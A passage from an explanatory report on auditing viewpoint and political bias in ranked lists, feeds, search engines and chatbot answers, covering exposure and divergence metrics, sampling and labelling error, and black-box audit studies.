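But several pairs usually share a question. If ten pairs are about zoos and the model favours zoos, it will tend to pick the argument for zoos in all ten, so the tenth pair adds less information than the first. Pairs can also share an argument, and one unusually good text may win several times. In the extreme case, where the question alone decides every result, 200 pairs on 20 questions give only as much information as 20 coin tosses, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

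Statisticians describe this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when pairs on the same question are no more alike than any others and 1 when they all come out the same way. With m pairs per question, the width of the interval grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten pairs per question and a ρ of 0.1, the standard error is multiplied by √1.9, or about 1.38. The 200 pairs then give as much information as about 105 independent pairs, and the interval includes 50%.

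| How the 200 pairs are spread | Interval if ρ = 0.1 | Interval if ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 questions, 1 pair each | 52.2% to 65.8% | 52.2% to 65.8% |
| 40 questions, 5 pairs each | 50.9% to 67.1% | 49.9% to 68.1% |
| 20 questions, 10 pairs each | 49.6% to 68.4% | 47.6% to 70.4% |
| 10 questions, 20 pairs each | 47.4% to 70.6% | 44.1% to 73.9% |

With only 10 or 20 questions, the true intervals are a little wider still. Instead of guessing ρ, an auditor can draw whole questions at random, with replacement, recalculate the percentage, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the result varies. Drawing individual pairs would ignore the correlation between pairs from the same question. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, resampled individual pairs for some of its intervals, even though the 2,419 pairs being compared came from only 14 topics.

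Adding new questions therefore helps more than adding pairs on existing questions. For a margin of five points either way, an auditor needs about 384 independent pairs. With five pairs per question and a ρ of 0.1, the auditor needs about 540 pairs on 108 questions. Even then, the interval accounts only for sampling error. If the panel had underrated the arguments "for", so that a fair judge would pick them 55% of the time, only four of the nine points would be bias, and adding more pairs would not reveal the panel's error.

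The auditor also needs to separate a lean towards "for" from a political lean. Suppose "for" is the left-wing side in half of the 200 pairs and the right-wing side in the other half. The model picks "for" in 69 of the 100 pairs where it is left-wing and in 49 of the 100 where it is right-wing. The lean towards "for" is nine points, because the average of the two figures is 59% and an even split would be 50%. The lean to the left is ten points, which is half the difference between the two figures. If "for" had been the left-wing side on every question, the auditor would have seen only the 69% and could not have told how much of it came from each lean.

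Opposite leanings can also cancel out in the average. A model that always chose "for" on ten questions and "against" on another ten would score 50%, but readers would get a one-sided ranking on every one of those questions. The auditor should publish the result for each question as well as the average, even though ten pairs are too few to prove a moderate bias on any single question.

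## Measuring the balance of a whole list

Suppose a new pool holds five equally good arguments on each side of the zoo question, and a ranker that scores them one at a time gives each argument for zoos a score 0.01 points too high. Sorting by score then puts all five arguments for zoos above the five against. A page that shows the top five results contains no argument against zoos, although the average scores of the two sides differ by only 0.01.

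Singh and Joachims (2018) illustrate the problem in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* with six applicants for a programming job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score gives the men 64% of the exposure and the women 36%, although the groups' average scores differ by only 0.03. Singh and Joachims report that the women get 30% less exposure than the men, but their formula gives 45%. Auditors therefore have to measure the finished list as well as the choices behind it.

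### From places to exposure

Those percentages rest on the logarithmic discount, the most common assumption about how attention falls down a list:

weight of place j = 1 / log₂(j + 1)

The first five places have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, and the tenth has a weight of 0.29. A side's exposure is the sum of the weights of its places. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a simple test that requires both groups to have the same exposure. No order of the original ten zoo arguments, eight for and two against, can pass this test, because the two objections get only 36% of the total exposure even when they are ranked first and second.

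Other curves give different results for the same lists:

| Weight of place j | Share for objections in first and second place | Share for objections in ninth and tenth place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / j | 51% | 7% |
| 1 / log₂(j + 1) | 36% | 13% |
| 0.8^(j − 1) | 40% | 7% |

The last curve assumes that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next 80% of the time. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) used it alongside the logarithmic curve in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*. The right curve depends on how people go through the results. For a voice assistant that reads out only one result, every place after the first has a weight of zero.

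### Checking the list from the top down

Readers stop at different points, and each of them has seen only the results above that point. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, therefore compared the mix in the top 10, the top 20 and so on with the mix in the whole list, and counted the early checks most. On a list of ten this would always give a perfect score, because the top ten is the whole list. Draws and colleagues check after every result instead. Their discounted difference is

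Σ |pᵢ − q| / log₂(i + 1)

where pᵢ is the share of objections among the first i results and q is the share they ought to have. Researchers usually divide the sum by its highest possible value, so that 0 is fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. The example below leaves that step out.

Two example pages each show five results from the same pool of eight arguments for and two against. The first page lists four arguments for, then one against. The second alternates, starting with an argument for. The table shows what each position adds to the score when q is 20%, the objections' share of the pool, and when q is 50%.

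| Results so far | Weight | First page: objections so far | Added if q = 20% | Added if q = 50% | Alternating page: objections so far | Added if q = 20% | Added if q = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0% | 0.126 | 0.315 | 50% | 0.189 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.250 | 33% | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0% | 0.086 | 0.215 | 50% | 0.129 | 0.000 |
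| 5 | 0.387 | 20% | 0.000 | 0.116 | 40% | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Total | | | 0.51 | 1.40 | | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The first page looks fairer than the second when both are compared with the pool's own shares (0.51 to 0.66), but less fair when they are compared with equal shares (1.40 to 0.62). Only q differs between the two comparisons. The metric doesn't determine q, so someone has to choose it before the calculation.

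The scores also need a baseline. A page with five arguments for zoos and no objection scores 0.59 against the pool's shares, which is better than the alternating page's 0.66. Random shuffles of the ten arguments would also average 0.66, and would leave both objections out of the top five 22% of the time. So neither page is evidence of bias on its own. An auditor should shuffle each pool a few thousand times, score the results, and check whether the ranker's average over many questions lies outside what the shuffles produce.

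Gezici and colleagues noticed that, with equal shares, the first result always adds 0.5, whichever side it takes, because one text can't be half for and half against. Most of the alternating page's 0.62 was therefore unavoidable.

### Two other ways to measure the gap

The discounted difference handles two groups. For several viewpoints, researchers compare whole distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

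KL(P, Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

P(s) is the share of viewpoint s among the first i results, Q(s) is the share it should have, and the sum runs over all viewpoints. The result is 0 when the two mixes match. Weighting this value by 1 / log₂(i + 1) and summing over the list, as before, gives the discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yang and Stoyanovich introduced this version for rankings, and *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) still uses it.

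The divergence has no upper limit, and with many viewpoints its highest possible value for a given pool is expensive to work out. Draws and colleagues therefore proposed a discounted version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both mixes with their midpoint R = (P + Q) / 2 and never exceeds 1:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, R) + ½ KL(Q, R)

The three measures give these totals for the two zoo pages, again before normalisation:

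| Measure | First page, pool's shares | Alternating page, pool's shares | First page, equal shares | Alternating page, equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted difference | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| Discounted Kullback–Leibler | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.67 | 1.05 |
| Discounted Jensen–Shannon | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

All three measures favour the alternating page when the standard is equal shares, but they disagree when it is the pool's shares. The standard is then 20% objections, and after two results the first page has none and the alternating page has 50%. In the discounted difference, these are gaps of 20 and 30 points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the same for both pages, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is larger for the page with no objections. An auditor who picks a formula is therefore also deciding whether leaving a minority out is worse than showing too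 much of it.

In *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021) scored all 32 possible patterns of for and against in a list of five arguments, using a pool split four to one between the two sides. On a scale from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair), the Kullback–Leibler measure gave 0.15 to a list with only the majority side and 1.00 to a list with only the minority side.

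In a pool split four to one, a list of only majority arguments has a divergence of log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32, and a list of only minority arguments has a divergence of log₂(1 / 0.2) = 2.32. Both lists are completely one-sided, but the first is much more likely to arise by chance. If each of five places went to a side at random in those proportions, all five would go to the majority about a third of the time and to the minority about three times in 10,000. The measure is therefore reasonable for detecting a ranker that departs from its pool, but it is a poor guide to what readers miss, because a list with no minority arguments can score close to fair.

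When the target is an equal split, the asymmetry disappears and the score no longer shows which side is underrepresented. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes work at LinkedIn, warns that the score is then the same whether men or women are missing from the top results.

### Diversity is something else

Alpha-nDCG, which Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, rewards a list for adding something new. A person first marks which points each text contains. The gain from a text is then

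Σ (1 − α)^(number of earlier texts with the same point)

summed over its points. With α at 0.5, the value used in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), the first text to make a point earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The gains get the usual discount by rank, and dividing by the best achievable total gives a score where 1 is ideal. Clarke and colleagues first introduced α to allow for mistakes by the people marking the texts. A repeated point keeps some value because the earlier text may not really have made it.

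If the two "points" are the two sides of the zoo question, the alternating page scores 1.00, the first page 0.86, and a page with no objections 0.69. These scores are the same whether objections make up a fifth of the pool or half of it. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues likewise found identical alpha-nDCG scores for pools split evenly and four to one, and concluded that the measure can't be used to test for proportional representation.

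This measure suits the coverage standard better if each distinct reason counts as a point. But a list can then score well with varied arguments for only one side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) makes this objection to rerankers that select texts unlike those already chosen. Texts on one side can differ in argument and wording. For example, arguments about a zoo's breeding programme, jobs and elephant rides can all support the same conclusion. Removing repetition therefore doesn't limit how many texts from one side appear.

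### How the measures behave in practice

Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues also measured unfairness in the top five results from the 21 systems submitted to Touché in 2020. For each question, they treated the side with fewer relevant arguments as the one to protect. Relevance had a weak negative correlation with unfairness (Kendall's τ was −0.08 for the discounted difference and −0.27 for the Kullback–Leibler measure), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The more relevant of two systems was also the fairer one in about 54% of pairs by the first measure and 63% by the second.

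The result suggests that improving either relevance or balance doesn't reliably improve the other. It doesn't show that the two conflict, because the organisers had never asked for balance. The two unfairness measures also agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.35, so they put roughly a third of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. A developer with a choice of metrics could often find one that makes its ranker look fairer.

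To find out which metric suits which case, Draws and colleagues simulated rankings with a known amount of bias. They built three pools of 700 viewpoint labels about zoos, with 300, 240 or 180 objections, and varied the bias in 21 steps from strongly favouring objections to strongly disfavouring them. For each step they generated 1,000 lists and looked at how clearly the scores separated one level of bias from the next. Their recommendations for two groups were:

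| Mix of sides in the pool | Mild bias | Medium bias | Severe bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven | Difference | Difference | Difference |
| In between | Difference | Difference | Kullback–Leibler |
| Nearly even | Difference | Kullback–Leibler | Kullback–Leibler |

They advise against a third measure from Yang and Stoyanovich, based on the ratio between the sides, because its normalised scores could exceed 1. For several viewpoints at once, they recommend the Jensen–Shannon version, but its scores are low. Even the strongest bias for or against one of seven viewpoints produced an average score of no more than about 0.21, so these scores are not comparable with those from the discounted difference.

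Lists with no bias averaged about 0.08 on the discounted difference, even with 700 items, where chance matters far less than on a page of ten. The most extreme bias towards objections scored 1, while the most extreme bias against them averaged between 0.55 and 0.85. The metrics are therefore least sensitive when a minority view is pushed to the bottom, which is the case auditors usually worry about.

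### More than two sides

Labeling texts only as for or against can make a lopsided list look balanced. Suppose three texts say that zoos have faults but do some good, and three demand that every zoo close as soon as possible. On the seven-point scale of Draws and colleagues, which runs from −3 to +3, the first three would score +1 and the other three −3, so the list would average −1 despite having three texts on each side.

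The measured balance also depends on how neutral texts are counted. If a page has two arguments for zoos, one against and two neutral overviews, objections make up 20% of all results but 33% of those that take a side. The simulations grouped neutral texts with supporting ones, while other studies leave them out. Neutral was the most common label for the news articles that Gezici and colleagues collected, so this choice can affect the score more than the choice of formula does.

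Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, designed a metric for richer labels, called normalized discounted viewpoint bias. Each text gets a place on the seven-point scale and up to seven kinds of reason, such as moral, economic or ecological. The metric has three parts, each computed from the top down with the logarithmic discount:

- polarity bias, which is how far the average stance is from neutral
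- stance bias, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of stances and an equal share for all seven
- logic bias, which is how unevenly the kinds of reason are spread within each stance

The total is a weighted average of the three sizes, with a plus sign if the list leans towards support and a minus sign if it leans towards opposition, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

The researchers applied the measure to the top 50 results from two search engines in December 2021, for 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms. The totals ranged from 0.20 to 0.53 in absolute value. For "atheism vs theism", the two engines had totals of −0.32 and 0.32, but their polarity scores were −0.07 and 0.03, so both lists were close to neutral on average. Nearly all of each total came from the other two parts, and the slight lean in polarity determined its sign. Publishing the three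 parts separately keeps readers from mistaking such totals for a strong disagreement. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) uses the polarity and stance parts separately to build search pages with a chosen level of bias.

The metric also defines balance as equal shares, so it is unsuitable for questions with a scientific answer, as its designers acknowledge. Its stance component is always high for the first one or two results because one text can't represent seven stances.

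### Wrong labels

All these formulas assume correct stance labels. In the search engine study, six experts reached an agreement of 0.90 on stance after discussing a trial batch and revising their labels for it. Gezici and colleagues' crowdworkers, who labelled whole news articles, reached only 0.35.

An automatic labeller can handle far more lists, but its mistakes tend to hide bias. Suppose it recognises 80% of objections to zoos and mistakes 10% of supporting texts for objections. If objections make up 20% of the pool and 50% of the first pages, it will report 24% and 45%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 21 without any change in the ranking. When the two error rates are known, the auditor can undo this:

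true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For the first pages, that is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50.

The correction works only if the error rates apply to the texts in question. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, point out that search results differ from texts in general because the engine has selected them for relevance. They suggest running the same query on a separate, labelled collection and measuring the error rates on those results. In their test, which used 97 queries and groups of Wikipedia articles rather than stances, plain counting gave an average error of 0.013 to 0.025 in the discounted difference. Their best correction reduced this to 0.011 to 0.017, but another raised the error for geographic groups from 0.013 to 0.043.

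Those lists were at least 50 results long. On a page of five where the labeller finds no objections, the formula gives a true share of −14%, which is impossible, so people should label short lists by hand.

### Skewed pools and cancelling averages

A ranker that reproduces the skew of its pool scores well against that pool, so the auditor must also compare the pool with a wider collection. If objections make up half of the wider collection but only a fifth of both the pool and the page, the retriever has cut their share by 30 percentage points and the ranker has left it unchanged. Labelling everything a search engine has indexed is impractical, which is one reason Gezici and colleagues used equal shares as their target. Some earlier researchers used the combined results of several engines as the norm, but those engines may share a bias. An outside auditor's best option is probably a hand-labelled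 sample from several different sources.

Opposite tilts can cancel out in an average over many questions. Gezici and colleagues record the direction of each tilt by subtracting the exposure of texts against a position from the exposure of texts for it. They measured the top ten news results from Google and Bing on 57 American controversies this way. The average was about 0.11 for both engines, which is close to balanced. When they averaged the size of the tilts regardless of direction, they got 1.34 for one engine and 1.08 for the other.

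A score of 0 on the second average, which they say an unbiased engine would get, is too strict a standard. If a coin toss decided whether each result was for or against, the average size would be about 1.3. Chance would produce a smaller but still substantial average here, because most of the articles were neutral. The average size therefore needs a shuffled baseline too.

The first average hid a political lean because "for" is the liberal side on legal abortion but the conservative side on the Cuba embargo. Relabelling the same results as liberal or conservative showed that both engines leaned the same way, by 0.63 and 0.66 on the political scale.

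Tilts can also cancel out across repeated runs of one question. Singh and Joachims define exposure as an average over all the rankings a system might produce, which makes sense for a job applicant who appears in many searches but can mislead for a contested question. If a ranker puts every argument for zoos on top in half of its runs and every objection on top in the other half, both sides get equal exposure on average, even though every reader sees a one-sided list. Auditors who average over runs should also publish how far individual lists were from the standard.

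## Checking rankers already in use: feeds, news and AI search

An auditor who has assembled the pool of zoo arguments can compare a ranker's list with everything it could have picked. Outsiders almost never have the pool for a ranker already in use, but they can send a query or open an account and record what comes back. Researchers call this black-box access, and most independent audits of search engines, feeds and chatbots rely on it.

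### Fixed queries and clean browsers

Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*, show how much control this takes. Between April and June 2024 they sent 3,766 queries about LGBTIQ+ issues to Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, a small British search engine. They covered 32 locations in eight countries and repeated the process three times. Each query went through a fresh browser with no cookies or user account, over a connection registered in the right region. If two engines give different results for the same query from the same city, the difference is due to either the engines or chance, and the repeats help show how much is chance.

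Auditors can instead record what volunteers see, usually through a browser plug-in. The searches are real, but the auditor can't choose the queries, so a difference between two engines' results may come from differences between their users.

About half of these queries were neutral ("gay rights") and half were hostile ("gay agenda"). For queries about topics, hostile wording raised the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation from 2% to 14% on Yandex and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. An audit about zoos should therefore include "zoo cruelty" and "benefits of zoos" as well as "Should zoos exist?", and report the results for each separately. Hostile queries about LGBTIQ+ people moved Yandex and Mojeek results to the right, while hostile queries about individuals, many of them campaigners against LGBTIQ+ rights, moved results to the left. An average over all hostile queries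 would have hidden both shifts.

Audits of chatbots need repeated runs even more than audits of search engines do. Minici and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini for news on ten topics, ten times each, and compared the sets of links by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of links two sets share divided by the number of different links across both. The median was 0.8, which for two lists of ten links means about nine in common. That overlap is reassuring, but the measure ignores the order of the links.

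An audit also needs a baseline to compare the results with. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied political searches on Twitter and measured the bias in the posts being ranked separately from the bias that the ranking added. Both contributed substantially to what users saw. Most auditors can't separate the two and have to use a different baseline, such as another search engine, a feed in date order, opinion polls or press coverage. The choice of baseline can change which way a system appears to lean.

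### Feeds that adapt to the reader

What a feed shows depends on the account's past activity, which depends in turn on what the feed showed it earlier. Auditors have no query to hold fixed, so they create artificial accounts, known as sock puppets, and give each one a political history.

The platform may not respond to that history. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 such accounts and a check made before any measurement. An account passed if more than 35% of the videos TikTok recommended to it were political and more of those political videos matched its intended side than the other side. The researchers retrained accounts that failed and dropped those that failed again. Without this check, TikTok could have looked even-handed because it hadn't detected the accounts' politics. Because of the check, the results describe only accounts for which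 the training worked.

Most sock puppets follow a script, which makes their behaviour unrealistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model run each account instead. They placed 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey-based typology of American voters. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

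Eighty accounts shared each persona, and the researchers varied the age, gender or location that X could see. Writing π for the behaviour, s for the visible attribute and Y for the outcome, such as the share of right-leaning posts, they estimated

effect of the attribute = E(Y | s₁, π) − E(Y | s₀, π)

where E is the average. An ordinary comparison of young and old users would mix X's response to age with differences in what young and old people click. Here the behaviour stays the same. Averaged over all personas, the attributes had almost no effect, but significant effects on single personas were about twice as common as chance would produce, and they went in different directions.

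To measure political lean, Morosini and colleagues compared X's "For You" feed with its "Following" feed, which then showed posts in date order. "For You" contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. It showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Bandy and Diakopoulos reported in 2021 that Twitter's algorithmic feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan ones.

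"For You" includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the gap between the two feeds reflects both which posts were retrieved and how they were ranked. The result also predates X's move to Grok-based ranking, and anyone repeating the study would first have to check that a chronological feed still exists.

### Ten posts out of a hundred

No outsider has yet published a comparable audit of a feed that a general-purpose language model ranks. The closest substitute is the simulation that Pagan and colleagues published in April 2026, in which GPT-4o Mini, a Claude model and a Gemini model each picked ten posts out of a hundred. The posts were real ones from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Because the researchers had the whole pool, they could define bias simply:

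bias = share among the selected posts − share in the pool

Five of the six prompts asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or controversial, and the sixth was just "Rank these posts." Three models, three platforms and six prompts make 54 combinations, with 540,000 selections in all.

On average, all three models favoured posts with high polarisation scores on every platform. The effect was about twice as large on X as on Reddit or Bluesky, although a few combinations on X slightly favoured posts with lower scores when the prompt asked for posts of general interest or popular ones. How often the models picked toxic posts depended much more on the instruction. The Claude and Gemini models picked a higher proportion of toxic posts than the pool contained when asked for engaging posts, and a lower proportion when asked for informative ones.

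X was the only platform where the researchers could estimate authors' politics. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool and, on average, about 27% of those the models selected. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the pool and about 39% of the selected posts. Pagan and colleagues describe this as inverting the platform's political composition, which is too strong, because right-leaning authors still had the larger share. The models were given only the text of the posts, so the lean must come from something in the writing or the subject matter.

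The bare instruction to rank was among the most biased prompts. It raised the left-leaning share by 14.4 percentage points, and the request for controversial posts raised it by 16.7, while the request for popular posts left it almost unchanged. The paper gives these increases as 0.144 and 0.167. Its main text calls the second figure percentage points, but six values of that size could not average nine points, whereas fractions fit the average. The "neutral" prompt was not fully neutral, because it ended, like every other prompt, with a request to order the posts "from most to least relevant". It specified no reader or purpose, so the model had to decide what the posts should be relevant to.

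Subject matter may explain part of the lean. On X, posts about news and social concerns made up 41% of the pool, and the neutral prompt raised their share by 35 points. If left-leaning authors in the sample wrote more about news, a model that ranked news higher would favour them regardless of their views. But the prompt asking for engaging posts also raised the share of news, by 28 points, and it was the only prompt under which right-leaning authors gained, so subject matter can't be the full explanation. Comparing left- and right-leaning posts on the same topic would help to separate the effect of topic from that of viewpoint.

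The political finding also rests on a small number of people, despite the 540,000 selections. The X data contained 279 authors, so about 50 leaned left if they all posted equally often. Two small language models guessed each author's politics from the profile and up to 20 posts. The researchers labeled 37% of authors "unknown" because the two models disagreed or couldn't determine a leaning. Sampling the same authors repeatedly makes the averages more precise for this sample, but gives little evidence of how the ranking models would treat other people's posts.

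For arguments, the most serious limitation is that the researchers cut every post after 200 characters. A post that opens with "I used to think zoos were cruel" and then explains why the writer changed their mind would reach the ranker without the explanation. The simulation also left out likes, replies and users' histories, which real feeds use. Still, the same posts and models produced a lean of more than 16 points under one instruction and none under another. A developer could therefore try to correct the lean by changing the instruction, provided that somebody measures the result.

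### When a chatbot lists the news

Minici and colleagues tested chatbots with live web search. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, and collected Google News results for the same topics. They labelled outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a private site that places news sources on a scale from extreme left to extreme right and grades their accuracy.

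| System | Different outlets per topic | Political lean compared with Google News | Accuracy grade compared with Google News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 11.1 | Further right | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | Further right | Slightly lower |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | Slightly further left | No clear difference |
| Google News | 19.8 | – | – |

The gap in outlets was statistically significant for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude but not for Gemini. Claude favored official and advocacy sources, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Human Rights Watch. Readers get these sources' information without a journalist as intermediary, but the official sources give them a government's account of its own policy.

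The result for accuracy depended on who did the grading. Claude scored slightly below Google News on Media Bias/Fact Check's grades, but all three chatbots scored above Google News on the reliability list that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

GPT-4o-Mini also ranked OpenAI's partner outlets higher and gave them more places than the other systems did. Money is one possible reason. Another is that publishers without a deal may block OpenAI's software from reading their pages. A deal evidently doesn't guarantee prominence, since the Guardian announced one in February 2025 but was among the papers that the chatbots showed less often than Google News did.

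Describing the user as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, left- or right-wing made no significant difference to any of the main results. A left-wing and a right-wing user therefore get much the same tilt, which resembles what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. The audit covers a single week, one request format and models that have since been replaced. The requests went through the developers' programming interfaces, so people using the apps may have seen different lists.

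### AI search beside ordinary search

To compare AI search fairly with ordinary search, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) pairs the sources in Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results for the same query and country.

The broadest comparison so far is Zhang, Ye and colleagues' *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025). In mid-2025 they put 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, and to ordinary Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 results from the ordinary engines. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. Only 38% of websites appeared in both kinds of search.

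Every engine, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average on the same political ratings that Minici and colleagues used, so this is weak evidence of a bias specific to AI search. The queries came mainly from trending topics, and only 4% came from a set of controversial questions. Entertainment was the largest category, so much of the lean may reflect which news sites write about celebrities. Zhang and colleagues also report that Grok had the smallest share of neutral answers, at 16%, but they counted an answer as neutral only if its sources averaged exactly zero on the political scale. That test is too strict to be very informative, because it treats a slight lean the same as an extreme one.

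The two audits seem to disagree about concentration. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini spread its attention less evenly over outlets than Google News did, while Zhang and colleagues found that AI engines spread theirs slightly more evenly than ordinary search. Both used the Gini index, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of links and approaches 1 when one outlet gets nearly all of them. For n outlets with x₁, x₂, … links and an average of x̄,

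G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The index counts only outlets that appear at least once. A chatbot that cites two outlets five times each has a Gini of 0. One that cites one outlet five times and five others once each has a Gini of 0.33, although its readers see three times as many outlets. Also, one audit covered ten-item news lists and the other covered the whole web, so both findings can be true. Auditors should publish the number of outlets next to the index.

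Zhang and colleagues also found that the pages AI engines cited were easier to read than Google's results. In samples of 10,000 pages, the average reading level was US school grade 14.6 for the cited pages and 18.2 for Google's. A postgraduate reading level is hard to believe for Google's results, and menus and lists of links may have inflated both numbers. If the gap is real, it could affect which side of a dispute gets cited, since campaign groups tend to write more simply than academics.

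### One set of results, three baselines

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted the parties and politicians mentioned in search results and chatbot answers, regardless of who published the pages. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, automated browsers in five countries sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers put similar questions to Copilot and ChatGPT. They extracted every name from the headlines and web addresses on the first page of search results, and from the chatbots' answers.

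Equal mentions for every party is a weak standard when some parties have a hundred times as many voters as others, so the researchers also compared mentions with polls, previous election results and press coverage. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of press coverage. Using newspapers as the standard removes nearly half of the apparent excess over the polls, because newspapers were already giving these parties a lot of attention. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than the press did.

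The audit didn't record whether a mention was favourable, so a headline warning about a radical-right party counted the same as one praising it. Mentions of any party were also rare on some engines, and on Bing in Europe only 7% of results named one. The chatbot findings are based on 128 European answers and 77 American ones.

For the US presidential election that year, the researchers also asked which issues mattered most. On Google, 83% of the issues mentioned were ones that Republican voters cared about more. Much of this came from classifying the economy as a Republican issue, and without the economy the figure was 62%. The other three engines were more balanced.

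### Answers as hidden rankings

A chatbot that writes an answer about zoos instead of listing links still ranks arguments, by choosing which to include, which to put first and how much space to give each. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured each of these choices separately, using a professional debater's list of key points as the pool of possible arguments. They collected 6,645 answers from eight models in July and August 2026, with five runs for each topic and length. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked which points each answer made, and it agreed with two human annotators slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

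Coverage is the share of points an answer asserts. Priority depends on which points an answer keeps when it has to be short. A point is "core" for a model if at least three of five answers assert it at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Depending on the model, 13% to 22% of points were core, and 26% to 35% never appeared at those lengths. These shares partly reflect consistency, because models whose answers varied more between runs had fewer core points, whether or not they had clear priorities.

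Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that a point gets. If a clause makes two points, half its words count towards each. For example, if a 100-word answer has 24 words on breeding alone and a six-word clause about both breeding and research, breeding gets 27%. The researchers also recorded which side an answer opened with, and whether it raised points only to dismiss them.

They classified the points on 19 topics as libertarian or authoritarian, and those on nine topics as economically left or right. The table shows how far each model's lean exceeded the slight lean of the debater's list. Positive numbers show a difference in the libertarian or left-wing direction.

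| Model | Social, coverage | Economic, coverage | Economic, priority | Economic, elaboration | Opens with a left-wing point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.247 | +0.075 | +0.055 | +0.191 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.445 | +0.102 | +0.116 | +0.314 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | +0.390 | +0.162 | +0.157 | +0.373 | 61% |
| Grok 4 | +0.345 | −0.048 | +0.026 | +0.098 | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.312 | +0.179 | +0.159 | +0.280 | 56% |
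| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.389 | +0.167 | +0.174 | +0.278 | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | +0.341 | +0.181 | +0.146 | +0.254 | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.334 | +0.121 | +0.099 | +0.202 | 59% |

Every model leaned libertarian on social topics on all three measures, but Grok 4 was an exception to the left lean on economic topics. Its raw scores were slightly to the left on all three measures, but its coverage leaned less to the left than the list itself, and on the other two measures any additional lean beyond the list's was no larger than the variation between runs. Dismissals mostly strengthened the libertarian lean, because models more often raised authoritarian points only to reject them. On economic topics, though, counting only the points a model endorsed moved Claude and Grok slightly to the right.

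The economic openings are weaker evidence of a political lean than they seem. Left-wing points make up 53% of the economic list, so a model that picked its opening point at random would open with a left-wing one about 53% of the time, not 50%. Several of the topics are also proposals to subsidise something, where the left-wing side is presumably "for", so a tendency to favour the "for" side could look like a political lean.

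These measurements also don't show whether the favoured arguments were better. If the evidence that capital punishment deters crime is weak, a model that mentions deterrence briefly and rebuts it is giving it due weight, but the measures would still record a libertarian lean. The auditor would need human quality ratings for each point to tell due weight from bias, just as with a ranked list.

### Why the audits point in different directions

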